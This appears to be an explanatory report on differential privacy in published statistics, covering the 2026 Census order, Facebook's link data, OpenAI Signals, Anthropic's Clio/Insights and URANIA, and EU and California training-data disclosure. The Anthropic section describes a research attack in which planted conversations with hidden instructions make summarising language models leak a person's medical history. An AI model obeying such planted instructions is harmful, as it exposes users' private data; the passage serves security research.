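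The example is a serious problem for grouping, but the order allows other kinds of coarsening. If the Bureau also rounded each total to the nearest five, a reader could work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 27 and 33 workers. Whether that range is vague enough is a legal question. The Bureau could also withhold the fifth total.

Either remedy depends on somebody noticing the problem, which is easy with five totals and four firms but much harder with millions of overlapping figures. Differential privacy tracks and limits what all the releases together can reveal, so nobody has to find each dangerous combination. According to Hart, the Bureau has yet to say what method will replace this accounting.

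### What has changed so far

The first visible effect was a delay to new estimates from the American Community Survey, the only source of local figures on most of its 40 or so topics, such as income, housing costs and education. In 2025, the Census Bureau had scheduled the survey's one-year estimates for September 11, according to its *What's New with the ACS Program*. On August 4, 2026, the Bureau announced that it could not yet set a date for the new estimates because it was still looking for a way to publish them that complied with the order.

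A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to urge a timely release. The signatories included the American Statistical Association, the National Association of Home Builders and the market research company Nielsen.

In October the Census Bureau scheduled the estimates for release on the 29th, about seven weeks later in the year than in 2025. They cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a simpler set of tables. Smaller places depend on the five-year estimates. On December 4 the bureau said it was working to release those in January 2027.

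Cook and Lachanski said in August that the Bureau would not discontinue any product because of the order. It will not change data it has already published, so the noisy 2020 Census figures will remain in use for the rest of the decade. Other products will change at different speeds.

| Product | What the Bureau plans |
|---|---|
| American Community Survey | A gradual change, with the first fully compliant five-year file in 2029 |
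| County Business Patterns | A search for alternatives to noise |
| Quarterly Financial Report | A return to suppression |
| Employment data that rely on state records | Continued noise until the states revise their agreements |
| 2030 Census | A demonstration product in mid-2027 and decisions in 2028 |

The employment data are an exception because about a dozen states supply their records on the condition that the Bureau adds noise. For now, the Bureau must keep using a method that its parent department calls inconsistent with its policies.

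Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the Department had enough technical evidence for the order and consulted enough experts. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the order in court, and the Department does not appear to have amended it.

### Was distrust the cause?

The technical reasons for using noise still held in June 2026. The attack on the 2010 tables still worked, and differential privacy still did better than the alternatives in the Bureau's tests. But the Bureau had adopted the method at its own discretion, and no statute required it. The Department could therefore remove it with a single order, without having to show that another method was better.

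Differential privacy also had few defenders among the people who used the figures. Many had criticised the noise for years, and their complaints gave the Department a respectable public reason for the ban. Even the coalition that wrote in September 2026 defended the survey rather than differential privacy, and asked the Department only to resolve the delay. One signatory, the National Congress of American Indians, had complained in 2022 about how the Bureau consulted tribes on the new system. Many users who depended on detailed data had come to see differential privacy as the threat, although it was a way to publish that detail lawfully and they had a strong interest in having one.

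Distrust alone does not explain the timing of the order. The Bureau announced differential privacy during Trump's first term and kept it through the worst of the dispute and the entire Biden administration. Distrust also does not explain the order's scope, because few users had asked the Bureau to give up swapping.

Dwork attributes the order to "political interest, not scientific merit", and contends that it fulfils a promise by the architects of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term. Dwork is not neutral about the method, but other evidence also suggests that the administration had wider aims for the census. In September 2026 it proposed to leave noncitizens without green cards out of the 2030 count and to drop the questions on race and ethnicity, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. This evidence does not prove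 why the Secretary signed the order in June, but it makes the ban a poor guide to what distrust among users would have led to without political backing.

The demonstration product planned for 2027 should provide better evidence of what users prefer. Users will be able to compare the detail left after coarsening and suppression with the noisy figures they received for 2020, and some may prefer the 2020 figures.

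## What has happened when technology companies published privacy-protected statistics?

Technology companies also publish statistics with added noise, mostly about how people use their products. These figures don't decide elections, and outsiders rarely had exact versions before. The largest early example was a Facebook dataset for academics. Researchers complained about its noise, and one of them later found a much larger error in the underlying data.

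### Facebook's link data

In 2018 Facebook agreed to let academics study its effects on elections. It was under pressure because the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about millions of its users without their consent. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One to choose the researchers. In February 2020 researchers gained access to data on 38 million web links, each shared publicly more than 100 times. The data include counts of views, clicks, shares and reactions for each link by month, country, age and gender, and for US users also by estimated political leaning.

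King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty. They thought that publishing only totals, vetting researchers and auditing their analyses would protect users well enough. Facebook took a stricter view of privacy law, and after more than a year of talks King and Persily accepted differential privacy because the company considered it legally safe. They called it "a technological solution to a political problem". In its announcement, Facebook (2020) promised that researchers could publish their findings without its approval, apart from a check for confidential data.

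The *URL Shares FAQ* from Meta, Facebook's parent company, says the unit of privacy is a single action, such as one person sharing one link. Facebook published the noisy counts unadjusted, so a link can have a negative number of views, or more shares without clicks than total shares. Researchers therefore had the noisy measurements from the start, whereas the Census Bureau withheld its own until 2023.

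They still needed special methods to use them. Georgina Evans and Gary King warn in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that noise can make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reverse it. The simplest case is a straight line fitted to predict one quantity from a noisy count:

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + σ²)

Here V is the variance of the true counts and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the relationship looks half as strong as it is. Because Facebook published the noise levels, researchers could correct for this, and Evans and King wrote software to help them.

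Noise also builds up when researchers add counts together. With three gender categories, seven age groups and 31 months, each link has 651 counts per country. If the noise in each count had a standard deviation of 10, the noise in their total would have a standard deviation of about 255 (10 × √651). Most of those counts are close to zero, because people mainly interact with a link in the month after it first appears. Meta therefore suggests dropping the later months. Keeping one month would leave 21 counts and cut the standard deviation of the total's noise to about 46.

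Some researchers complained that this still made the data useless for studying single links or small sets of links, which disinformation research often requires. King and Persily had conceded that the noise would hide small groups and make some valid questions impossible to answer. Researchers also asked for basic summaries of each variable, such as its quartiles. Meta replied that it could not meet all these requests because every extra statistic uses up some of the privacy budget.

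Other users were satisfied. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) used the data to estimate the popularity of news sources, and reported that the noise was low enough for reliable estimates. Both reactions make sense. A news source has many links, and when a researcher adds up their clicks, the real total grows faster than the noise.

### Half of the US users were missing

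In September 2021 Facebook admitted that its US figures covered only about half of its US users. It had left out everyone whose political leaning it could not estimate, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). At least 110 researchers had received the data, and dozens of papers relied on it, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

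Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, discovered the gap by comparing the dataset with figures that Facebook had published separately about its most popular content, as Feinberg reported in the Independent. The documentation of the noise could not have revealed the problem, because the noise would have been the same whether the counts covered all users or half of them. If a link had 20,000 likes in the US and half came from the missing users, the count would be 10,000 too low, while noise with a standard deviation of 255 would rarely shift it by more than about 500.

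In an addendum to their earlier study of the dataset, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on one important statistic, their estimate of the share of clicks on Facebook links that went to fake news in December 2018.

| Data | Fake news as a share of clicks |
|---|---|
| Nielsen's representative sample of users, all links | 2.5% |
| Nielsen's sample, only links in the Facebook dataset | 7% |
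| Facebook dataset, corrected | 7% |
| Facebook dataset, as first released | 10% |

The increase from 2.5% to 7% comes from the rule that a link needed 100 public shares to enter the dataset. People who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly, so more of these links qualify. The increase from 7% to 10% comes from the missing users, who clicked on fake news less often. The noise has little effect on a share calculated from so many clicks.

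For this statistic, the 100-share rule distorted the result more than the missing users did. But Facebook had disclosed the rule, and Allen and colleagues could test its effect with outside data, whereas nobody could adjust for missing users they didn't know about. The mistake also made Facebook look worse than it was, so it is less likely that the company had doctored the data.

The error still damaged trust. One researcher told The New York Times, as quoted on Slashdot, that academics "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data". But researchers kept using the corrected dataset. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) describes five groups of US users, from most liberal to most conservative, and a sixth whose leaning is not defined.

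### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI began publishing regular statistics about ChatGPT in February 2026 under the name Signals. They include the share of messages about work, the most common topics, and the age groups of the people sending messages. The current release is version 3.0 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Download data and methodology*).

The documentation OpenAI published with version 1.0 states a privacy-loss budget of ε = 2, with one message as the unit of privacy. It includes a formula for the noise but no figure for the typical error, though a reader can work out a rough upper limit.

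Each month's statistics come from a sample of 100,000 messages. One message can appear in up to 21 tables and can count for up to 1.5 messages in each, because OpenAI gives some days more weight. For the bell-shaped Gaussian noise that OpenAI uses, the combined effect of one message is Δ = √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, then has to satisfy

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

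where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With ε = 2 and δ = 1/100,000, the smallest σ that works is about 14 messages. The true noise is probably smaller. Most messages never enter the sample, which protects them already, and OpenAI uses this to reduce the noise it adds.

For a topic that accounts for 40% of a month's messages, the errors compare as follows.

| Source of error | Usual limit, in percentage points |
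|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.03 |
| Rounding to three decimal places | 0.05 |
| Testing 100,000 messages instead of all of them | 0.3 |

The noise added for privacy therefore barely changes the main figures, but it matters more in small categories. If the sample had only 30 messages on some topic from a small state, noise of 14 would make that figure nearly useless. OpenAI warns that figures based on fewer messages vary more, but doesn't say by how much.

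Classification mistakes could be larger than all three errors in the table. A language model decides whether each message concerns work. If 40% of messages do, and the model wrongly labels 1% of the others as work, the published share rises by 0.6 percentage points.

The protection has limits too. At ε = 2, the published figures could raise an observer's suspicion about one message from 50% to 88% in the worst case. OpenAI states no guarantee covering all the messages of someone who sends hundreds a month, although random sampling makes it unlikely that many of them are used. OpenAI also sets δ at one divided by the number of messages sent in the period by users in its sample. With δ around this level, a method that published one random message in full could still meet the definition. OpenAI's method releases only noisy tallies, so it would not fail in that way, but a smaller δ would make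 the formal guarantee stronger.

The launch report (OpenAI, 2026) describes differential privacy more simply, as a way to "guarantee that the underlying data cannot be reverse-engineered". The technical documentation claims only that it is difficult to learn about any particular message. A reader who relies on the launch report could easily expect more protection than the mathematics provides.

OpenAI discloses that its figures exclude users who say they are under 18 and those who have opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) adds that the figures omit business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and so probably understate business and technical use. Readers of the Facebook data had no such warning about the missing users.

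### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic studies conversations with its chatbot Claude through a system that it first called Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. Its results are mainly written descriptions of what people do, which can capture uses that nobody thought to list in advance. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, outline the main stages:

1. A Claude model reads each sampled conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
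2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers so that similar answers have similar numbers, and an algorithm sorts them into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few users.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
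5. Another model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more is acceptable.

None of these stages provides a formal guarantee, because nobody can calculate how much one conversation changes the odds of each summary a language model might write. Clio's designers acknowledged in 2024 that its rich descriptions make formal guarantees "difficult to apply", in a passage that Liu and colleagues quote.

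The minimum cluster size does not provide a guarantee either. If a cluster is one conversation short of the minimum, adding one more makes its summary appear. Ordinary rounding fails for the same reason.

Exact percentages can also reveal figures that the system withholds. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, with frustration reported as low in 70% and medium in 29%. The system withholds the high-frustration category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it helps somebody learn about an identifiable person.

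### Can an attacker plant conversations?

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could make such a system reveal a particular person's private details. The attacker writes conversations meant to land in the same cluster as the target's, with hidden instructions that lead the models to include those details in the summary. The team ran the attack on its own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real conversations from a public dataset. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right, and the automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

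Anthropic had meanwhile commissioned an outside audit. It gave a group at Imperial College London the summaries it planned to publish, a description of the risks it wanted to rule out, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to identify someone. The group could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that software. Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

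The audit shows that a capable attacker with two weeks could not extract a name from those summaries. The auditors examined finished summaries and did not plant conversations beforehand, so Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit does not rule out their attack. They are most concerned about outside researchers, or people the researchers know, who could learn the details of a study in advance and have a reason to interfere with it.

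In the appendix, Anthropic considered the risk of an attacker planting conversations and judged it very small. It publishes a sample's dates only after the study, and it draws conversations at random from a huge number. To use invented figures, if it sampled one conversation in a thousand, an attacker who needed 50 planted conversations in the sample would have to create about 50,000. The target's own conversation would also have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, however many the attacker planted.

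This is a strong practical defence against an attack on one chosen person. But it depends on the sampling rate, secrecy about dates and attackers' resources, all of which could change as Anthropic opens the system to more researchers. Annamalai and colleagues accept that the attack might require millions of conversations, but say malicious users reportedly create that many already. They conclude that only a formal guarantee would be enough. One of them, Peter Kairouz, works at Google and helped design its URANIA system, which has such a guarantee.

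### What a formal guarantee costs

URANIA drops clusters of conversations whose noisy size is too small. In the remaining clusters, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The model that writes the summaries receives only the keywords that are common in the noisy counts, not the conversations. Hidden instructions in a conversation can therefore influence which keywords the system counts, but they can't make the final model copy out somebody's text.

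Liu and colleagues tested URANIA on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified version of Clio, because Anthropic has not released the original code. They measured how many of the topics found by the simplified Clio also appeared in URANIA's summaries. The budgets in the table are totals for all parts of the system, including the choice of keywords.

| Total ε | Topics that URANIA also found |
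|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 under the weakest protection to 300 under the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the system systematically drops some kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. Rare uses are the most likely to disappear, because a small cluster is hard to distinguish from noise, and a researcher looking for unusual harms would miss them.

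Even the strictest setting is weak by the usual standards. At ε = 5, an observer's suspicion about one conversation could in theory rise from 50% to 99.3%. The setting that kept 72% of topics has a privacy budget similar to that of the 2020 Census redistricting data.

In direct comparisons, a language model acting as judge chose URANIA's surviving summaries over the unprotected ones 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because common keywords produce shorter and more focused text. But both kinds scored poorly when the judge rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

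Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, report a test in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against URANIA and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect attack. They call URANIA's protection significantly stronger, but the attack barely worked on either system. An attack using planted conversations would test the difference more rigorously.

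Knop and Liu also describe ε as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions". The system they tested limits the influence of a single conversation, and Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an unsolved problem. As with OpenAI's launch report, the explanation for a general audience describes stronger privacy protection than the technical document does.

### Who decides what researchers can study?

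In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude. The groups were a Stanford University lab that studies social uses of language technology, a University of Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and received summaries and counts from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May.

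The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. In the Oxford group's early results, people tended to be in a more positive mood when Claude was warmer. METR's preliminary analysis suggests that newer models save programmers more time. It relies on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI, though these estimates correlated with real times from an earlier study.

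All these findings depend on Claude classifying conversations correctly, and no person reads the conversations to check. Anthropic admits that this makes errors hard to catch. For example, if a group asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong, and the results will exaggerate how often problems occur. The groups could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. But people in WildChat use chatbots more casually, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories with Claude's users. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad wording had produced false descriptions.

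The groups may publish findings that embarrass Anthropic. Its contracts let it review their work only for privacy, confidential information, details that could help people misuse Claude, and accuracy. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, told the researchers why, and published the exact results the researchers had received.

But Anthropic paid for the analysis and chose the groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them. Its staff made the final decision on what to share. Facebook had given up more control over who could do the research, since Social Science One approved researchers without the company's involvement. This did not prevent the missing-user error, because the researchers still relied on Facebook to prepare the data.

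Some researchers object to this dependence in general. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports their complaint that AI companies release only the data they want people to see. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, said, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets of conversations that people agreed to share. It has 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025, between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

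The Observatory is large enough for many purposes. Even if each person counted only once, a share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The greater uncertainty comes from relying on volunteers. People with sensitive problems may not take part, and those who do may behave differently because they know that others will read their conversations. Company data avoid most of this bias, but the company chooses the questions, or at least the researchers. Neither source can replace the other, though a large disagreement between them would be a useful warning, as it was with Facebook.

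Outside evidence matters most when a company publishes a figure about harm. In October 2025 OpenAI released estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress, and critics asked for the evidence behind them. Signals is of little help in checking these estimates because its public tables put messages about relationships and personal reflection in the same category as greetings and role play.

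Rates like these are especially sensitive to classification errors because the condition is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are in distress. A classifier correctly flags 90 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the others, or about 100 people. The company would report 190 users in distress, nearly twice the true number, and more than half of those would be false alarms. Noise as large as the upper limit for Signals would usually change the 190 by less than 30. To judge such a figure, readers would mainly need to know how often the classifier is wrong and who decided the right answers.

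## Would noise help in publishing statistics about training data?

Laws in the European Union and California now require AI companies to describe the data they use to train their models, but these descriptions contain hardly any figures. Rights holders and researchers want more detail, but developers resist, mainly to protect trade secrets. Differential privacy is poorly suited to this dispute because it would hide whether a particular work is in the data, which many readers want to know, and reveal the overall mix, which developers want to keep secret.

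### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the Union to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and developers of models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in.

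| Topic | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Total size | One of three ranges each for text, images, audio and video |
| Public datasets | The name of any that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are already publicly known |
| Websites crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content (for smaller companies, the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer) |
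| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

The Commission left the exact mix of sources and any list of individual works out of the form, partly to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission replaced precise figures on size and composition with broad ranges. The think tank had proposed precise figures while the Commission was drafting the form.

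The ranges are already too broad to separate most new models. The highest range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that this range includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face.

### What developers have filed

In January 2026, none of the leading developers had published a summary of its training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five documents to assess, and one of them, from Microsoft, was not labelled as a summary. Many more summaries appeared shortly before August 2, 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), for example,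 is dated July 29.

By August 7, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 public summaries and believed that 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one.

The Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The small French developer Pleias has an A+ for both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. These grades measure how fully and clearly a developer filled in the form, not whether the answers are true. They also depend on how much detail the form requires. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored well with a summary that describes only licensed data, for which the form requires little detail.

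OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that a developer can complete the form while disclosing little. OpenAI ticked the highest size range for text, images, audio and video. The only public dataset it named is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and it did not say which of the many versions it used. In the space for domain names, it described types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". The Lab found in August that no developer had listed the websites it crawled.

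The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as security, and that the EU's technology commissioner did not name the companies. In early December the Lab said the Office was still investigating the summaries. The Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly but will not check whether particular works were in the data.

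### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the law's 12 disclosure topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers may give sizes as ranges. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

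PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions in their first filings. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few paragraphs. It gives the size of the data as "trillions of tokens" and states that the data may include copyrighted works and personal information.

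Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also contends that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the law gives competitors a roadmap (Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

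California replies that the law covers ordinary commercial speech, because the information helps consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Its lawyers add that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. OpenAI's few paragraphs support the claim that high-level descriptions are enough, at least if California accepts them as sufficient.

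A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the court finds that this one fails the strictest First Amendment test.

### Who wants to know what

Readers of these summaries have different questions:

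- Novelists, artists and news publishers ask whether a developer used their work.
- Members of the public ask whether the data include their posts, photographs or conversations.
- Researchers ask how much of the data is in each language or on each subject. Those who test models also ask whether the test questions were in the data, because a model may have memorised the answers.
- Competitors would like to know which sources a developer chose and in what proportions.

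Some of these questions concern a single item and others the whole corpus, meaning the full collection of training documents.

### A corpus of a billion documents

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 50 million of them about medicine. The developer publishes the medical count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, and the unit of privacy is one document. As with the firm's count of 40 employees, the noise changes the count by at most 6 in 95% of draws, which is too small to notice in a count of 50 million.

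Mistakes in sorting the documents matter far more than the noise. People can't read a billion documents, so a language model would have to sort them. If it put 1% of them in the wrong category, the count for one category could be wrong by up to ten million. For example, if 50 million of the documents were medical, the model might miss 1% of those and label 1% of the others as medical. The published count would then be 49.5 million plus 9.5 million, or 59 million, which is 18% too high.

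A reader who knew these error rates could correct the count:

true count = (published count − f × N) / (1 − f − m)

Here N is the number of documents, f is the share of non-medical documents that the model labels as medical, and m is the share of medical documents that it misses. The formula gives (59 million − 10 million) / 0.98, or 50 million. But the developer has to estimate f and m by having people check a sample. If they checked 10,000 non-medical documents and found 100 mistakes, the estimate of f would be 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. That alone would make the corrected count uncertain by about two million, so readers would gain much more from a careful check of the model's labels than from a precise description of the noise.

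The noise becomes large enough to matter if the developer wants to protect whole publishers. Suppose one publisher supplied two million documents. A guarantee of ε = 0.5 for each document gives this publisher only ε = 1,000,000, which is no protection. Guaranteeing the publisher ε = 0.5 requires noise with a scale of four million, and 95% of draws fall within about 12 million of zero. The medical count of 50 million could then be off by 24%. In a breakdown into 100 categories averaging ten million documents each, the noise could exceed the typical count.

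Capping each publisher's contribution reduces the noise but distorts the count. With a cap of 10,000 documents, the noise would usually change the count by no more than 60,000. But suppose ten large publishers supplied two million medical documents each, and smaller sites, all below the cap, supplied another 30 million. The capped count would be 30.1 million, although the developer trained the model on 50 million.

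Protecting a person or a literary work is harder still, because neither corresponds to a fixed set of documents. Details about one person may appear on pages by many authors. If 200 websites have copied a novel, protecting each page at ε = 0.1 protects the novel as a whole only at ε = 20. The developer would have to find every copy to do better.

### Can totals reveal one document?

An attack called membership inference uses published statistics to test whether a particular record was in the data. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (Oakley, Stites and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A publisher draws n records from a population and releases the average of each attribute. The attacker receives a target record and has to decide whether it came from the dataset or from the wider population.

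With documents, the attributes could be words. Let x̄ⱼ be the share of documents in the corpus that contain word j, and μⱼ the share of all web pages that do. Let yⱼ be 1 if the target document contains the word and 0 if it does not. One standard attack calculates

score = Σⱼ (x̄ⱼ − μⱼ) × yⱼ

and guesses that the document was in the corpus if the score is above some threshold. This works because a document in the corpus slightly raises the share for every word it contains. Another standard attack compares how probable the target would be under the two sets of shares.

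One word's share reveals almost nothing about whether a document was included, but thousands of shares together can reveal it. In a set of n documents, each document shifts a share by about 1/n, while chance moves it by about 1/√n. Across d unrelated words, the total shift grows in proportion to d, but the chance movements partly cancel and grow only with √d. The total shift is therefore roughly √(d/n) times as large as the chance variation. For 1,000 documents and 4,000 words, the ratio is about 2, so the attack would often succeed. For a billion documents and 1,000 published figures, it is about 0.001, so this attack would be hardly better than guessing.

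Real attributes are often related. For example, a page that mentions "diagnosis" is more likely to mention "patient". Oakley and colleagues designed an attack that accounts for these relationships, and it outperformed both standard attacks on five test populations. The simple ratio therefore does not guarantee safety, but it does suggest that a short table of exact totals for a huge corpus poses little risk to any one ordinary document, so noise would add little protection.

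Repeated releases are riskier, and the EU requires developers to update their summaries at least every six months if further training changes the content. Suppose a developer published exact totals before and after removing one publisher's documents, and changed nothing else. A reader who knew about the removal could subtract the totals and learn how many documents that publisher had supplied, just as the colleague learned about Ana. Noise that protects single documents would not hide a difference of two million documents.

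### What differential privacy would hide and reveal

A rights holder who tries to prove that a developer used a particular work is attempting membership inference. Differential privacy limits this test regardless of who performs it or why. At ε = 0.5, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unused works can detect at most about 8% of the works the developer used.

A noisy list of websites would have the same problem. To protect each site at ε = 0.5, a developer could publish a "yes" or "no" for every site on the web, with each answer having only a 62% chance of being true. If the developer had crawled one site in ten, about 85% of the "yes" answers would be false. A newspaper could learn very little from its own entry, and the developer could dismiss any awkward "yes" as noise. The EU's requirement for an exact list suits the purpose much better, if developers comply with it.

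Even with an exact list, a developer that crawled ten million domains would have to name only one million of them, so a small site's absence would not show that the developer hadn't crawled it. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used protected content from an unlisted site, but this is voluntary.

A noisy count might give some help to researchers looking for test questions in a training corpus, though even an exact count would not show which questions to drop. If 120 of a test's 500 questions appear in the corpus, and no document contains more than one of them, noise at ε = 0.5 would usually leave the count between 114 and 126. But a single web page might contain the whole test. Adding or removing that page could change the count by 500, so the noise would need a scale of 1,000, twice the number of questions.

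The noise would, however, hide almost nothing from competitors. If 30% of the documents are computer code, an error of six documents in a billion changes that share by less than a millionth of a percentage point. Differential privacy is not meant to hide such general facts, which are often what the developer wants to keep secret. Noise therefore would not address xAI's complaint that competitors could copy its choice of data.

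A developer could also add enough noise to obscure the mix of data. Making the share of code uncertain by five percentage points would require errors as large as 50 million documents. Researchers would lose as much precision as competitors, and a published range of 25% to 35% would be easier to understand than noisy counts.

### Adding noise during training

Developers can also use differential privacy to train a model, which is different from publishing noisy statistics about its data. At each training step, the usual method calculates how each example would change the model, caps the size of each change, adds the changes together and adds noise to the total. This guarantees a limit on what the finished model can reveal about any one example.

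Adding noise to a published table does not stop a model from repeating its training data. A developer could add enough noise to protect a count of the private letters in a corpus, but a model trained on that corpus without differential privacy could still repeat one of the letters word for word. Training with differential privacy does not make it safe to publish exact tables either. Even with noisy tables, the privacy losses add up. If a developer uses ε = 8 for training and ε = 0.5 for noisy statistics from the same data, the two together guarantee only ε = 8.5.

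Private training also would not settle a copyright dispute. The developer would still have copied and used the work, and the rights holder would find it harder to prove this from the model's output. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions filters that reduce personal information in the training data, but not differential privacy.

### Noise, ranges or inspection?

| Question | Most suitable answer |
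|---|---|
| How big is the corpus, and what share of it is code? | A range |
| How many user conversations about health did the developer train on? | A noisy count, with each user as the unit of privacy |
| Which websites supplied the most content? | An exact list |
| Did the developer use this novel, or this person's posts? | Inspection of the corpus |
| Which test questions are in the corpus? | Inspection of the corpus |

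Publishing a range works well when the main concern is protecting a trade secret and no individual is at risk, but the range must be narrow enough to be informative. Maynard observes that the EU's top range for text includes both models trained on 12 trillion tokens and models trained on 50 trillion. Ranges that double in size, such as 10 to 20 trillion, 20 to 40 trillion and 40 to 80 trillion, would separate them without giving competitors an exact figure.

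Noise is most useful for data about a developer's own users. Their conversations can be sensitive, outsiders have good reason to want totals, and the developer knows which account each conversation came from. If a developer counts at most 20 conversations per user and protects each user at ε = 0.5, the noise will usually change a count by no more than 120. That would barely affect a count of 30,000 conversations about health, but it would hide a group of 50 conversations in a rare language. A noisy count would also be clearer than what the EU now requires, which is only a "yes" or "no" about user data and a description of the products it came from. OpenAI, for example, answered "no" to using interactions with "the AI model" and "yes" to using data from its other products, which it said may include interactions with ChatGPT.

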